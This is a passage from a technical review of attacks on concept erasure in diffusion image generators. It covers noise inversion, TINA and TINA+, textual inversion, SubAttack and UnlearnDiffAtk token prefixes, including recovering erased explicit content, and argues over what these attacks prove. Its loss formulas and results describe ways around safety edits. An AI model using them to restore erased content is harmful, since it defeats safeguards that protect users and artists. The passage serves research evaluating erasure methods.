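The likelihood measure also can't detect a starting noise that already contains the picture. The formula uses only the length of the starting noise, $\lVert z_T\rVert$, which is about 128 for genuine noise. An array with a church plainly visible in it would therefore count as ordinary noise if its length were 128.

Rusanovsky and colleagues also found many different starting noises for the same picture. They began with an unrelated photograph, found a latent that the autoencoder decodes into it, and adjusted that latent over 3,000 steps until it decoded into the target picture. Then they inverted the adjusted latent to get a starting noise. With ten unrelated photographs, they got at least ten well-separated noises, all of which reproduced roughly the same picture. They suggest that erasing a concept completely may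 therefore be intractable.

But the noises differ because the autoencoder decodes many different latents into nearly the same picture, which has nothing to do with what the denoiser has retained. The original model gives similar results, although ESD's relative distance for Van Gogh rose to 6.57, against 4.89 for the original. If no generator could pass this test, failing it is weak evidence about erasure.

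### The scrambled church

Rusanovsky and colleagues considered the objection that inversion is too powerful. They cut a picture of a church into 8 × 8 patches and shuffled them. They then inverted the scrambled picture on a model from which churches had been erased, regenerated it, and put the patches back in order.

The reassembled picture's CLIP similarity to the word "church" was only about 10% lower than the original's, but a classifier's confidence that it showed a church dropped from 0.99 to about 0.0001. Rusanovsky and colleagues acknowledge that nobody expects a model to forget scrambled churches, and that this ability to generalize seems to conflict with erasure.

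They reply that the pictures still differed on both measures. The intact church had a negative log-likelihood of 23,050, about 2 standard deviations below the value for random noise, while the scrambled one had 23,890, about 7 above it. The scrambled picture was also reconstructed at only 15 dB. In an appendix they add that inversion can find a reasonably likely noise even for a very unlikely picture, but the reconstruction is then poor, so a picture has to pass on both measures.

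This is a fair reply to the claim that inversion can reproduce anything equally well, but it doesn't settle what would happen with an unfamiliar concept. A scrambled picture has hard edges every few pixels and no continuous surfaces, so it is unlike nearly everything in the training data. A photograph of a French horn has smooth curves, ordinary lighting and a plausible background, all of which would be in the training data even if the instrument weren't. The photograph would therefore probably be much easier to invert than the scrambled church.

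### Inversion with an empty prompt

At a 2026 conference, Xiang and colleagues presented TINA, an attack that uses noise inversion without text. It avoids text because most erasure methods change how the model responds to words. If the prompt names the concept during inversion, the erasure interferes with the process. An empty prompt avoids this, but the small errors of standard inversion then build up and blur the result.

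TINA removes most of these errors by solving the equation for $z_t$ properly. At each of the 50 steps, the program starts from the standard estimate and adjusts $z_t$ over 25 rounds to reduce the mismatch between its two sides:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{fp}}(z_t) = \big\lVert a_t\,z_{t-1} + b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_\varnothing) - z_t \big\rVert_2^2$$

where $c_\varnothing$ is the encoded empty prompt. The precision of this search makes a large difference. For tench erased with ESD, Xiang and colleagues report 30% success for standard inversion with text, 46% for TINA with too few rounds and 70% for the full version. The erased model was the same each time, so a low score can reflect a poor search and not missing knowledge.

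Across eight erasure methods, TINA brought back Van Gogh's style in 44% to 80% of cases. The lowest figure was for STEREO, the method that searches for adversarial prompts during erasure. In the failures that Xiang and colleagues show, the layout of the painting survived but the brushwork and colours did not, and they think STEREO may have partly damaged the model's knowledge of the style. That would be evidence that TINA recovers old knowledge, since the starting noise could have encoded the brushwork but the model still didn't produce it. But imprecise inversion could also explain the failures, because when they left out the extra rounds, the layout also survived and the brushwork was lost.

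Xiang and colleagues showed that a successful reconstruction doesn't prove that the visual knowledge persists. The first paper, published earlier that year, had called such a reconstruction "definitive proof".

### What a network that knows nothing can reproduce

TINA+, Xiang and colleagues' August 2026 follow-up, replaced the denoiser with one whose weights were random. It ran the attack on 50 pictures in Van Gogh's style and 50 of Taylor Swift, and used the same classifiers as for erased models. Because the random network had never learned either concept, every success was a false positive.

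| Attack on the untrained network | Van Gogh's style (%) | Taylor Swift (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard inversion, empty prompt | 48 | 86 |
| TINA | 60 | 88 |
| TINA with a noisier starting point | 28 | 60 |
| TINA+ | 0 | 0 |

An extreme case shows how an untrained network can reproduce a face. Suppose the denoiser's output were always zero. The inversion formula would reduce to $z_t = a_t z_{t-1}$, which makes the latent fainter at each step. The sampler would then reverse these steps by dividing by the same factors in the opposite order. The "starting noise" would be a faint copy of the picture, and the reconstruction would be perfect although the network had contributed nothing. A network with random weights doesn't output exact zeros, but Xiang and colleagues found that its latent also shrank during inversion, when it should have grown into full-strength noise.

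The case also shows a weakness of the relative distance. If a denoiser always output zero, the noises for churches and for everyday photographs would all have almost no length. Their distances from genuine noise would be nearly equal, so the ratio would be close to 1 and the network would appear to have retained the concept of churches very well.

TINA+ adds a penalty for this shrinking. It tracks the squared length of the latent, which Xiang and colleagues call its energy. If one adds genuine random noise to a picture with latent $z_0$, the energy at step $t$ has a known mean and variance, with $D$ for the number of values in the latent:

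$$m_t = \bar\alpha_t\lVert z_0\rVert^2 + (1-\bar\alpha_t)D, \qquad v_t = 2(1-\bar\alpha_t)^2 D + 4\bar\alpha_t(1-\bar\alpha_t)\lVert z_0\rVert^2$$

The program measures how many standard deviations the actual latent is from that mean, and penalizes it only if it falls too far below:

$$r_t = \frac{\lVert z_t\rVert^2 - m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}}, \qquad \mathcal L_{\text{eng}} = \max(0,\,-r_t - 10)^2$$

TINA+ minimizes the sum of this penalty and the mismatch $\mathcal L_{\text{fp}}$. At the last step, $m_t$ is about 16,384 and the standard deviation is about 181, so the penalty begins only when the starting noise has over 11% less energy than expected. The energy of a faint copy of the picture would be about 90 standard deviations too low.

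TINA+ also starts from a noisier point. It replaces the first tenth of the inversion steps with random noise added to the picture's latent, because the energy measure is unreliable when there is hardly any noise. This change alone reduced the false positives, and combining it with the penalty eliminated them.

TINA+ still worked on the erased models. The table gives its success rates for five concepts and four of the twelve erasure methods in the study.

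| Concept | ESD (%) | Forget-Me-Not (%) | AdvUnlearn (%) | STEREO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style | 60 | 70 | 68 | 46 |
| Church | 90 | 92 | 92 | 78 |
| Garbage truck | 74 | 90 | 80 | 66 |
| Parachute | 84 | 94 | 88 | 80 |
| Tench | 64 | 82 | 80 | 66 |

AdvUnlearn changes only the text encoder, so its column shows roughly how well TINA+ does on a denoiser that certainly has the concept. The other methods' scores are mostly close to AdvUnlearn's. STEREO's are somewhat lower throughout, which could mean that it removed some of the knowledge or made the denoiser harder to invert.

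### What the control is worth

The energy penalty made TINA's successes stronger evidence of retention. Without the penalty, TINA reproduced Van Gogh's style in 70% of cases on the model erased with ESD and in 60% on the untrained network. A success was therefore only about 1.2 times as likely on the erased model. With that likelihood ratio, seeing a success would raise the estimated chance that the model had retained the style from 50% to 54%.

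With the penalty, the untrained network had no successes in 50 attempts. The true rate could still be above zero, and the largest rate $p$ that is reasonably compatible with this result satisfies

$$(1-p)^{50} = 0.05, \qquad p \approx 5.8\%$$

This is the one-sided 95% upper bound. TINA+ succeeded on 60% of the Van Gogh pictures with the ESD model, so the ratio is at least about 10, which raises a 50% chance to about 91%. Strictly, the numerator should come from a model known to have the concept. Using AdvUnlearn's 68% gives a similar ratio of about 12.

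These are rates per picture, and the 50 pictures for each concept aren't 50 separate models. Xiang and colleagues designed the penalty around the way this control failed, then tested it on the same kind of control, so the 0% shows that they fixed a known problem but doesn't rule out others.

A bigger limitation is that the ratio is evidence that the erased model kept Van Gogh's style rather than that it has learned nothing at all, and nobody believes the latter. A convincing test has to rule out the possibility that the model lost Van Gogh's style but kept everything else.

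### A control that can draw

The energy penalty tests whether a network behaves like a denoiser. A trained denoiser predicts arrays that resemble random noise and have about the right size, so running it backwards makes the latent grow as it should. When Xiang and colleagues tried TINA+ on the original Stable Diffusion, the penalty stayed inactive. It might well stay inactive on a working generator never trained on Van Gogh, because such a generator is also a good denoiser. In that case the penalty would not help prevent a false positive.

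Everyday use of noise inversion gives some reason to expect that it may reconstruct pictures of things a model never learned. *M-ErasureBench* (2025), a set of tests for erasure methods, notes that image editors widely use inversion to work on a reference picture, and that the inverted noise "inherently preserves concept-related information". People edit their own photographs this way, which the model has never seen. But it has usually seen many similar ones, so successful editing doesn't show that inversion works for an unfamiliar kind of thing.

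A study from outside the erasure literature comes closer. *A Sampling-Based Domain Generalization Study with Diffusion Generative Models* (2023) reports that a diffusion model trained only on dog faces could accurately reconstruct pictures of people, churches and even astrophysical data through deterministic inversion, with its weights unchanged. The model certainly held no knowledge of churches, but by the standard of the first TINA paper, the reconstructions would have been definitive proof that it did. The study is three years older than TINA+ and didn't use its energy penalty. The most useful thing we could learn about TINA+ is whether that penalty would have rejected the church reconstructions.

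No erasure study appears to have run noise inversion on a working generator known to lack the concept. Xiang and colleagues wanted to try TINA on PixArt, a generator with a different architecture, but PixArt couldn't draw tench, so they erased parachutes instead. TINA+ then brought back parachutes in 42 of 50 cases. If they had also run TINA+ on the unedited PixArt with pictures of tench, a high success rate would have been a serious warning that the attack might not depend on old knowledge. It wouldn't have been conclusive, because PixArt may have seen tench in training without learning to draw them on request.

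Blank Canvas Diffusion, the generator that Ren and colleagues trained only on photographs, would be a better control for Van Gogh. Its training data is known, it can generate images, and a fitted word has already failed to teach it his style. If TINA+ reproduced his paintings on it in 50% of cases, the likelihood ratio for ESD would fall from at least 10 to 1.2. If TINA+ could not reproduce his paintings on it but could reproduce ordinary photographs, the case for recovery would be much stronger.

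Xiang and colleagues also collected 50 optimized starting noises for each of four objects and recorded the erased models' internal denoiser activity for each noise. The noises showed little pattern, but the activity formed four clusters, one per object. They interpret this as a sign that the noises activate what remains of the concepts. However, each object had its own ESD model, so the clusters may partly reflect differences between the four networks. Even in a single network, noises that lead to pictures of fish and of churches would probably produce different activity whether or not the network had ever learned those concepts. Running the noises for all four objects through the same model, and then through a model never trained on those objects, would distinguish between these explanations.

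### Leaving the model more to fill in

Noise inversion is hard to interpret because the starting noise specifies the whole picture. Adding random noise instead destroys detail, which a trained model then replaces with what it has learned. *DiffusionCLIP* (2021) describes earlier findings that when a trained model removes random noise added to an unfamiliar kind of picture, the picture turns into the kind of thing the model was trained on.

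This suggests a more telling test of erasure, which is to add enough random noise to a photograph of a French horn to hide the tubing but not the general shape. A model that still knows French horns should often restore one, while a model never trained on them might turn the shape into a tuba. The amount of noise at which the model stops restoring the horn would measure how much the model contributes.

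Lu and colleagues have run two similar tests. In one, the erased model fills in a missing part of a picture. In the other, the original model carries out the first 5 or 10 of 50 sampling steps and the erased model completes the picture. After erasure with UCE, Van Gogh's style came back even when the original model had done only 5 steps. The latent is still mostly noise then, so the erased model still had to generate much of the picture.

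The result is stronger evidence of recovery than a full reconstruction is, but those 5 steps came from a model that could generate Van Gogh's style, and they may already have fixed the composition and main colours. Lu and colleagues assume that a model with no knowledge of a concept couldn't correctly fill in the missing part of a picture. That is plausible for a distinctive object but less so for a style, because the rest of the painting shows the style. A generator never trained on the concept could again serve as the control by completing the same half-finished pictures.

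## Attacks limited to one vector, a few tokens or readable text

Noise inversion gives the attacker an input as large as the picture's latent. Other researchers have limited the attacker to much smaller inputs, because if an attack succeeds with an input that can hold little information, more of the concept must have come from the model's weights.

Limiting an attack's input helps show that it recovers old knowledge only if the input is too small to teach the concept to a model that was never trained on it. Nobody has measured how much input such a model would need for any visual concept, so researchers have to judge whether a given limit is tight enough.

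### Up to five free vectors

*PROBE* (Xie, Zhang and Liu, 2026) applies textual inversion to erased text-to-video models. It argues that with the weights frozen, "any successful recovery must originate from information already encoded in the frozen parameters". This overlooks the information that the optimizer takes from example clips and stores in the fitted input. The paper describes that input as a single new vector, but Xie and colleagues fit five by default, and one or three for a few objects where using fewer made the optimization more stable.

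The examples for each object were 20 clips that the original model had generated. The search minimizes a sum of two errors:

$$\mathcal{L}(v) = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \epsilon - \hat\epsilon \rVert_2^2\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \hat z_0 - z_0 \rVert_2^2\big]$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss of textual inversion, where $\hat\epsilon$ is the erased model's prediction of the noise $\epsilon$. The second is an alignment loss that compares the clip's clean latent $z_0$ with $\hat z_0$, the clean latent implied by that prediction. Xie and colleagues added it because a vector trained on reconstruction alone can capture things that merely occur alongside the concept. For example, a vector fitted to clips of dogs might lower the error by producing grass and leashes without a dog.

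The alignment loss probably doesn't work in quite the way they describe. If the noisy latent is $z_t = s_t z_0 + n_t \epsilon$, then

$$\hat z_0 - z_0 = \frac{n_t}{s_t}\,(\epsilon - \hat\epsilon)$$

so at any given step the two errors are proportional. A vector that lowers one by drawing grass lowers the other too. What the alignment loss does is give more weight to the noisiest steps, where a model settles the broad content of a clip. Xie and colleagues note in their appendix that the two terms pull in the same direction on standard models. Adding the second raised the success rate for objects by 1.76 percentage points.

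They tested three erasure methods on CogVideoX-2B, an openly released video generator. NegPrompt is a form of negative prompting, and SAFREE steers the cross-attention during sampling. T2VUnlearning, the only one that changes the weights, fine-tunes the model with a low-rank adapter. The objects were the ten Imagenette classes, and the table gives the percentage that a classifier recognized.

| Erasure method | Weights changed? | Objects, named | Objects, attacked | French horns, named | French horns, attacked |
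|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 56.2 | – | 80.3 | – |
| NegPrompt | no | 25.0 | 35.0 | 24.4 | 29.7 |
| SAFREE | no | 14.5 | 19.5 | 7.4 | 10.9 |
| T2VUnlearning | yes | 7.4 | 10.3 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that every method leaves "measurable residual capacity". This is true of NegPrompt and SAFREE whatever the attack does, because they don't change the weights. These two methods are more useful for testing the attack. Under both, the model certainly still contained its knowledge of French horns, yet the attack recovered only a small part of what the steering had suppressed. An attack this weak could easily miss knowledge that T2VUnlearning had left behind.

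The evidence that T2VUnlearning left any knowledge of the erased objects in the model is also weak. The classifier's average rose by about three points under attack, but human viewers scored the attacked videos lower for showing the object than the erased model's ordinary videos (0.515 against 0.695). The viewers' scores also fell for NegPrompt and rose only for SAFREE. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the known gap between automatic measures and human judgment. Even if they are right, the only evidence that the objects returned is a three-point change in one classifier's average.

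They did not run the attack on a never-trained model. The closest they came to a control was comparing starting points for the search, using explicit content and the model erased with T2VUnlearning. The concept appeared in 28.90% of cases when the search began from the embedding of the concept's name, and in 19.43% when it began from random vectors. The second figure is almost the same as the 19.63% for simply naming the concept to the erased model.

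If the example clips had taught the concept, a random start should have worked better than it did. The dependence on the name suggests that the attack mostly exploits what the model still associates with nearby inputs. But the clips may have taught something even from a random start, since nobody measured how often a random vector produces the concept before fitting. The optimizer may also do badly from a random start.

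### Mixtures of known words

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Geometry of Interpretable Tokens*, restrict the fitted vector in a different way. In their attack, SubAttack, it has to be a weighted sum of embeddings that the model's vocabulary already contains:

$$v_{\text{att}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i v_i, \qquad \alpha_i = g(v_i) \ge 0$$

Here $v_i$ is the embedding of the $i$-th word or word piece, and $\alpha_i$ is its weight. A small network $g$ maps each embedding to its weight, and the optimizer adjusts only this network. Training uses the textual inversion loss and 100 pictures of the concept from the original Stable Diffusion 1.4. By default the sum runs over the 5,000 vocabulary entries closest to the concept. Weights can't be negative, because a negative amount of a word is hard to interpret.

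After fitting one vector, Chen and colleagues remove its direction from every embedding in the vocabulary and fit another. They repeat this until they have five vectors at right angles to one another. They generate a picture with each vector and count the attack as successful if any of the five pictures shows the concept.

They compared SubAttack with concept inversion, which fits one unrestricted vector and gets one picture. For each concept, the tests used 900 combinations of prompt and starting noise that produce the concept in the original model. SPM, one of the erasure methods, adds small adapters to the denoiser. The table gives success rates in percent.

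| Erasure method | Church, named | Church, word mixtures | Church, free vector | Van Gogh, named | Van Gogh, word mixtures | Van Gogh, free vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 9.3 | 91.3 | 82.0 | 5.8 | 81.0 | 75.2 |
| UCE | 6.6 | 82.7 | 81.9 | 71.4 | 98.3 | 95.7 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 51.6 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 21.6 | 96.3 | 93.3 |
| SPM | 43.8 | 84.9 | 76.7 | 43.8 | 82.8 | 81.7 |

SubAttack's lead comes at least partly from its extra tries. In a smaller test with explicit content on ESD, its success rate rose from 61.7% with one vector to 78.0% with five. Still, restricting SubAttack to mixtures of words barely reduced its success, as we would expect if the attack recovers old knowledge.

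But the restriction is looser than it sounds. SubAttack has 5,000 embeddings to combine, and 768 independent ones, one for each number in a vector, would be enough to build any vector if negative weights were allowed. Only the ban on negative weights prevents SubAttack from building some vectors, and we don't know how many useful ones it excludes.

Chen and colleagues also varied the number of available vocabulary entries, again with explicit content on ESD. Using only the 50 closest entries confines the fitted vectors to a space of at most 50 dimensions, yet the attack still succeeded 43% of the time, compared with 19% without an attack. Success rose to 82% with 500 entries and 98% with 5,000, then fell to 28% with the whole vocabulary. A larger vocabulary contains every mixture that a smaller one does, so the optimizer must have missed solutions that were still available. It could also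 miss a solution in a model never trained on the concept.

### Kirks, abbeys and oats

Chen and colleagues looked at which words had the most weight in the mixtures. For churches erased with ESD or UCE, the mixtures contained religious names and places, such as "mary", "abbey" and "rom", which they read as Rome, as well as "kirk", the Scottish and northern English word for a church. The word "church" itself was a large component for Forget-Me-Not and SPM, the two models that still drew churches quite often when the prompt named them.

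For Van Gogh, the mixtures included "vincent", "gogh" and "vangogh", along with "artist", "monet", "munch" and "oats". For a model from which ESD had erased garbage trucks, they included "dumpster", "bin" and "landfill". Chen and colleagues conclude that erased models retain a concept through related words, and that stronger erasure suppresses the obvious words but leaves the hidden associations.

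"Kirk" is the most persuasive of these. ESD and UCE both work from the concept's name, and nothing in either method would identify "kirk" as another name for the same thing. If the original model had learned from captions that a kirk looks like a church, the edits could well have left that association intact. Prompting the erased models with "a kirk" or "an abbey", without any optimization, would test this directly.

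The lists are weaker evidence than they look, though. Chen and colleagues chose the 5,000 candidates for their closeness to the concept, so related words were bound to be available. The lists also show only the top words, such as "abbey" and "kirk", which are a small part of a long sum. For the first vector fitted to churches on ESD, it took 547 entries to account for 90% of the squared weight, and for Van Gogh it took 668.

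The words with the largest weights don't fully explain why the vector works. When Chen and colleagues kept only the few dozen largest weights for explicit content, the concept was faint, and it strengthened gradually as they restored up to 1,500 weights.

There is also more than one way to break a vector into words. The first church vector gave appreciable weight to 885 entries. Since 885 vectors in 768 dimensions can't all be independent, many other sets of non-negative weights produce exactly the same vector. The model receives only the vector, so the choice of breakdown can't affect its output. Which words get the most weight depends partly on the network that assigns the weights.

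### Blocking the words

SubAttack also suggests a defence that serves as an experiment. Chen and colleagues removed the directions of the fitted vectors from every embedding, then reran the attacks from scratch. Blocking 100 of the 768 directions cut SubAttack's success rate on churches from 91% to 40% for ESD and from 83% to 3% for UCE.

Concept inversion was much harder to stop. In their test with explicit content on ESD, they removed the blocked directions from the attack's fitted vector as well. Removing 100 directions reduced the attack's success only from 85% to 76%. Reducing it to 9% took 390 directions, just over half of the space, and by then the defence had seriously damaged the model's response to harmless prompts.

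Blocking a handful of leftover words did not stop every attack, so those words were not the only way to reach the concept. We would expect this if the attacks teach the concept anew, because a vector with hundreds of free dimensions left could still describe it. But many different inputs may also reach old knowledge, as Beerens and colleagues found for Van Gogh's style when they searched the original model.

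### A few real tokens

An attacker who can only type text has far fewer inputs to choose from than one who can set embeddings directly. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), several of whom later built AdvUnlearn, introduced such a text attack, UnlearnDiffAtk, in *To Generate or Not?*. It adds three to five tokens (words or pieces of words) to the start of an ordinary prompt. The search for these tokens still uses the erased model's weights, but its result is text.

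The attack needs a target picture that shows the erased concept. Zhang and colleagues use the erased model as a classifier, on the principle that the best label for a picture is the prompt that best helps the model remove noise from it. Write $e(c)$ for the average squared denoising error on the target picture with prompt $c$. If all prompts are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the attack prompt $c'$ is the right label is

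$$p(c' \mid x_{\text{target}}) = \frac{1}{\sum_j \exp\{e(c') - e(c_j)\}}$$

where the sum runs over the possible labels $c_j$. Computing this would mean testing every rival prompt. To avoid that, Zhang and colleagues use the inequality

$$\exp\{e(c') - e(c_j)\} \le \tfrac{1}{2}\exp\{2e(c')\} + \tfrac{1}{2}\exp\{-2e(c_j)\}$$

The last term doesn't depend on $c'$, so the attack only has to make $e(c')$ small. This is the textual inversion loss, but with one picture and with real tokens instead of a free vector.

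The target picture can come from the internet and doesn't have to match the prompt, as long as it shows the erased concept. Zhang and colleagues say it supplies the search with "the semantic information of the erased content". Five tokens amount to about 78 bits, so the attack itself can hold very little of that information, and the picture mainly guides the choice of tokens.

The original prompt remains in place after the added tokens, and it usually names the concept. In one of their examples, the prompt to an ESD model is for a wheatfield with crows by Vincent van Gogh, and the prefix includes the words "leonardnon pedro", which tell a human reader nothing about brushstrokes. The natural interpretation is that the prefix disturbs the edit enough for the painter's name to produce his style again. In a model never trained on his work, the name would have no learned style to call up.

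However, UnlearnDiffAtk searches again for every prompt and starting noise, so its tokens, unlike a fitted word, don't have to work from many random starts. In timing runs by Chen and colleagues, successful searches ended after 85 and 384 seconds, when a detector recognized the concept, while others ran for over 20 minutes and failed. A search that tries many prefixes has many chances to produce the concept by luck, which matters most for models such as SPM that sometimes draw it even without an attack.

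### Tokens and free vectors on the same models

In *Co-occurring Associated Retained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran UnlearnDiffAtk and concept inversion on the same erased models, including several recent ones. SalUn retrains the weights that matter most to the concept. EraseDiff treats erasure as an optimization problem with a constraint that protects the model's other abilities. ReCARE, their own method, fits vectors that bring the concept back and then trains the model against them, while preserving harmless things that often appear with the concept. The table gives success rates in percent, with dashes for combinations they did not report.

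| Erasure method | Tench, named | Tench, few tokens | Tench, free vector | Van Gogh, named | Van Gogh, few tokens | Van Gogh, free vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 96.8 | 92.0 | 98.0 | 74.0 | 84.0 | 64.4 |
| SPM | 45.8 | 84.0 | 98.0 | 9.6 | 60.0 | 54.6 |
| UCE | – | – | – | 20.6 | 76.0 | 61.8 |
| ESD | 3.8 | 40.0 | 94.8 | 0.4 | 18.0 | 13.2 |
| EraseDiff | 0.2 | 10.0 | 87.0 | – | – | – |
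| SalUn | 0.0 | 2.0 | 91.6 | – | – | – |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.0 | 2.0 | 95.2 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 57.0 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| ReCARE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

For UCE, a few tokens raised the score for Van Gogh's style from 20.6% to 76.0%, close to the original model's 84.0% under the same attack. So short a prefix seems unlikely to have taught the style, so this is good evidence that UCE left it in the weights. We would also expect the style to survive an edit that changes so little.

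The results for tench are quite different. On the SalUn model, attacks using a few tokens succeeded only 2% of the time, while those using a free vector succeeded 91.6% of the time. In separate tests by Chen and colleagues, SubAttack succeeded 11.67% of the time on tench erased with SalUn. Success therefore rises steeply as the input becomes less constrained, as the teaching explanation predicts. Taken alone, the SalUn results might suggest that the free vector taught the model what a tench looks like.

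The large gap between token and vector attacks doesn't show whether SalUn's denoiser lost the concept of tench. AdvUnlearn leaves the denoiser unchanged, so the concept is certainly still there, yet AdvUnlearn's results, 2.0% and 95.2%, are almost the same as SalUn's. A large gap can therefore mean that the denoiser retains the old knowledge but ordinary text can't reach it.

ReCARE's results are evidence against the idea that these attacks teach the concept anew. A free vector made its model produce a tench only 0.4% of the time, although the model still draws well in general. On a standard set of everyday scenes, the distance between generated and real pictures was 14.32, against 14.12 for the original Stable Diffusion (lower is better). General damage could explain the similar resistance Lu and colleagues found, since the resistant models they tested were visibly worse at drawing other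 things, but it is a much less plausible explanation for ReCARE's result.

A fitted vector can't teach tench to every working generator, though a model never trained on tench might still be easier to teach than one trained to resist such vectors.

Success rates for styles vary widely between studies. Concept inversion brought back Van Gogh's style on ESD 75.2% of the time in tests by Chen and colleagues, but only 13.2% of the time in tests by Kim and colleagues. Chen and colleagues counted a picture as a success if the classifier placed Van Gogh among its top three styles, which may explain some of the difference. It is therefore safer to compare rates within a study than between studies.

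### Reading meaning into an optimized input

Research on language models gives a reason for caution about treating a readable attack as an explanation of what the model retains. If the vector for churches resembles "abbey" and "kirk", that resemblance may not show that the model's remaining knowledge of churches is tied to those words.

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, fitted soft prompts, which are the language-model counterpart of textual inversion, to five text-classification tasks. To interpret such a prompt, researchers commonly replace each vector with the word whose embedding is nearest. Khashabi and colleagues tested whether they could make those words say anything they liked. They chose 62 target texts, about half of them instructions for unrelated tasks and half random sentences, and added a penalty for straying from the target:

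$$\ell'(p) = \ell(p) + \gamma\,\mathrm{dist}(p,\,p_{\text{target}})$$

Here $\ell$ is the ordinary loss on the task, $p$ is the fitted prompt, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. On GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter language model, the nearest words typically matched the target text with a score of at least 94% (100% is a perfect match), and accuracy on the task fell by less than 2% on average. A prompt that made the model judge whether a film review was positive could therefore read like an instruction to write a question.

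The result doesn't apply directly to a single fitted word. Khashabi and colleagues studied classification, not image generation, and they found short prompts much harder to disguise, with the match falling below 60% for four vectors. SubAttack also differs because its vector is a sum of the listed words, not just close to them. But the general warning still applies to SubAttack, since the same vector can be broken down into words in several ways.

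UnlearnDiffAtk avoids this problem because the model receives exactly the tokens that the attacker reads. But a token's effect on the model may have little to do with its meaning to a person, as "leonardnon pedro" suggests. Researchers can test what a prefix contributes by removing the concept's name from the prompt. If the prefix alone still produces Van Gogh's style, it either encodes the style or leads the model to it; otherwise, the name must account for most of the effect.

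### Describing a concept without naming it

The strictest limit is to allow only readable prompts. *Erased but Exploitable* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) reports that such prompts, found without access to the erased model's weights, can bring back erased concepts across five erasure methods.

A readable prompt can't contain a picture, but it can describe the concept. If the erased model can draw brass tubing, coils and bells, it may be able to compose a French horn from a description of those parts, and so may a model never trained on French horns. Making the prompt more readable doesn't answer this composition objection.

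Even an attack of three to five tokens could teach the concept anew by describing it. Four words such as "coiled", "brass", "horn" and "bell" describe most of the instrument. UnlearnDiffAtk avoids this problem because the prefixes it finds don't seem to be descriptions, not because they are short.

The objection is stronger for some words than for others. "Kirk" and "abbey" name kinds of church, not parts of one, so a model trained without any images of churches would not have learned what they look like. If those words bring churches back, the erased model has very probably kept its knowledge of churches. The same goes for "vangogh", which is another spelling of the erased name. But a model trained on every painter except Van Gogh would still have learned "monet", "munch" and "oats", and might combine them into an image that a style classifier labels as Van Gogh.

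A prompt that describes the concept can still give useful evidence if researchers check the images for details the prompt leaves out. For example, a prompt could describe a French horn as a coiled brass instrument with a wide flared bell, without saying that the player puts one hand inside the bell or works the valves with the left hand. If an erased model reliably adds these details and a model never trained on the concept doesn't, they must have come from the erased model's weights. Researchers would miss this evidence if they only used a classifier to check for "French horn".

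Readable prompts also make the negative control much easier to run. An attacker has to refit a vector for a model with a different text encoder, but the same readable prompt works on any text-to-image model. Without optimizing anything, researchers could give a prompt that describes Van Gogh's style to Blank Canvas Diffusion, which Ren and colleagues trained only on photographs. If the result looked like a Van Gogh, the same prompt's success on an erased model would be no evidence that the style had survived.

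## The same attack and the same embedding on different models

A fitted embedding is a list of numbers, so researchers can feed it to any model that uses the same text encoder. When an embedding fitted on an erased model also makes the original model generate images of the concept, many conclude that the erased model inherited the concept. Others run one attack against several erasure methods and conclude that the methods it fails against removed more of the concept. Neither comparison includes a model never trained on the concept, so neither rules out other explanations.

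### Moving an embedding between models

Pham and colleagues fitted a word embedding to Van Gogh's paintings on erased models, then used it in the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, which also generated images in his style. They show sample images for this style only and report no success rate. Chen and colleagues report that the vectors found by SubAttack, which are mixtures of known words, also work on the original model.

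An embedding that produces Van Gogh's style in the original model already did so before the erasure, so the edit can't have moved the style to it. More likely, the edit blocked the painter's name and left alone an input that already worked. Pham and colleagues instead took their result as a sign that erasure merely remaps the concept.

UCE's rank-one edit for a single name shows how little a successful transfer tells us about where the concept came from. The edit turns each matrix $W$ into $W' = W + ua^{\top}$, where $u$ and $a$ are vectors. For any encoded text vector $c$,

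$$W'c = Wc + u\,(a^{\top}c)$$

The two models respond identically whenever $a^{\top}c = 0$. An attack on the erased model works best if it avoids the direction $a$, because the edit acts only there. Successful attacks will therefore tend to find inputs to which both models respond alike, and these inputs will transfer between the models regardless of the concept they encode. An embedding fitted to a teapot that was in neither model's training data should transfer just as well.

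That teapot would make a good control. Researchers could use the erased model to fit a word for something absent from the training data, check that the word works there, and then try it on the original model. If it transfers as well as the word for Van Gogh, transfer wouldn't be evidence of inheritance. Much worse transfer would make the Van Gogh result stronger evidence of inheritance than the arithmetic suggests. Pham and colleagues tested textual inversion on absent concepts but didn't test whether the fitted words transfer.

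Pham and colleagues also checked whether the words they had fitted on erased models could place a concept in new scenes. The erased models did about as well as the original on CLIP's measure of how closely a picture matches a text. They count this as a further sign that the models can still produce the concept. That is true, but it doesn't show where the concept came from, since Gal and colleagues had put users' own belongings into new scenes in the same way.

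*M-ErasureBench* transfers a word in the opposite direction, fitting it on the original model and using it on the erased one, to represent an attacker without access to the erased weights. This is a slightly better test of recovery. The original model can already generate the concept, so the optimizer can lower the error by finding a word that triggers this ability, and the word needs to describe the concept in less detail. But the optimizer can still add a description, and each word has plenty of capacity for one because the benchmark fits a separate word to each reference picture.

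### One attack on several erasure methods

The choice of erasure method greatly affects how often concept inversion succeeds. It shouldn't matter much if a fitted word could teach a concept to any capable generator. Xiang and colleagues ran the attack on models erased with ESD and with STEREO, which trains against adversarial prompts. For tench, the attack succeeded 40% of the time on ESD and 2% on STEREO. For explicit content the figures were 74.65% and 16.9%, and for Van Gogh's style 8% and 4%.

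The Van Gogh results are weak evidence about STEREO, because the attack succeeded only 8% of the time even on ESD. Chen and colleagues got a fitted word to work on ESD in 75% of cases, though with a more lenient classifier. Xiang and colleagues brought the style back on ESD 32% of the time by adding a few tokens. A free vector is a much larger input than a few tokens, so its 8% success rate probably reflects a poor search or poor fitting. However, the token attack had the advantage of keeping the original prompt and searching afresh for each picture.

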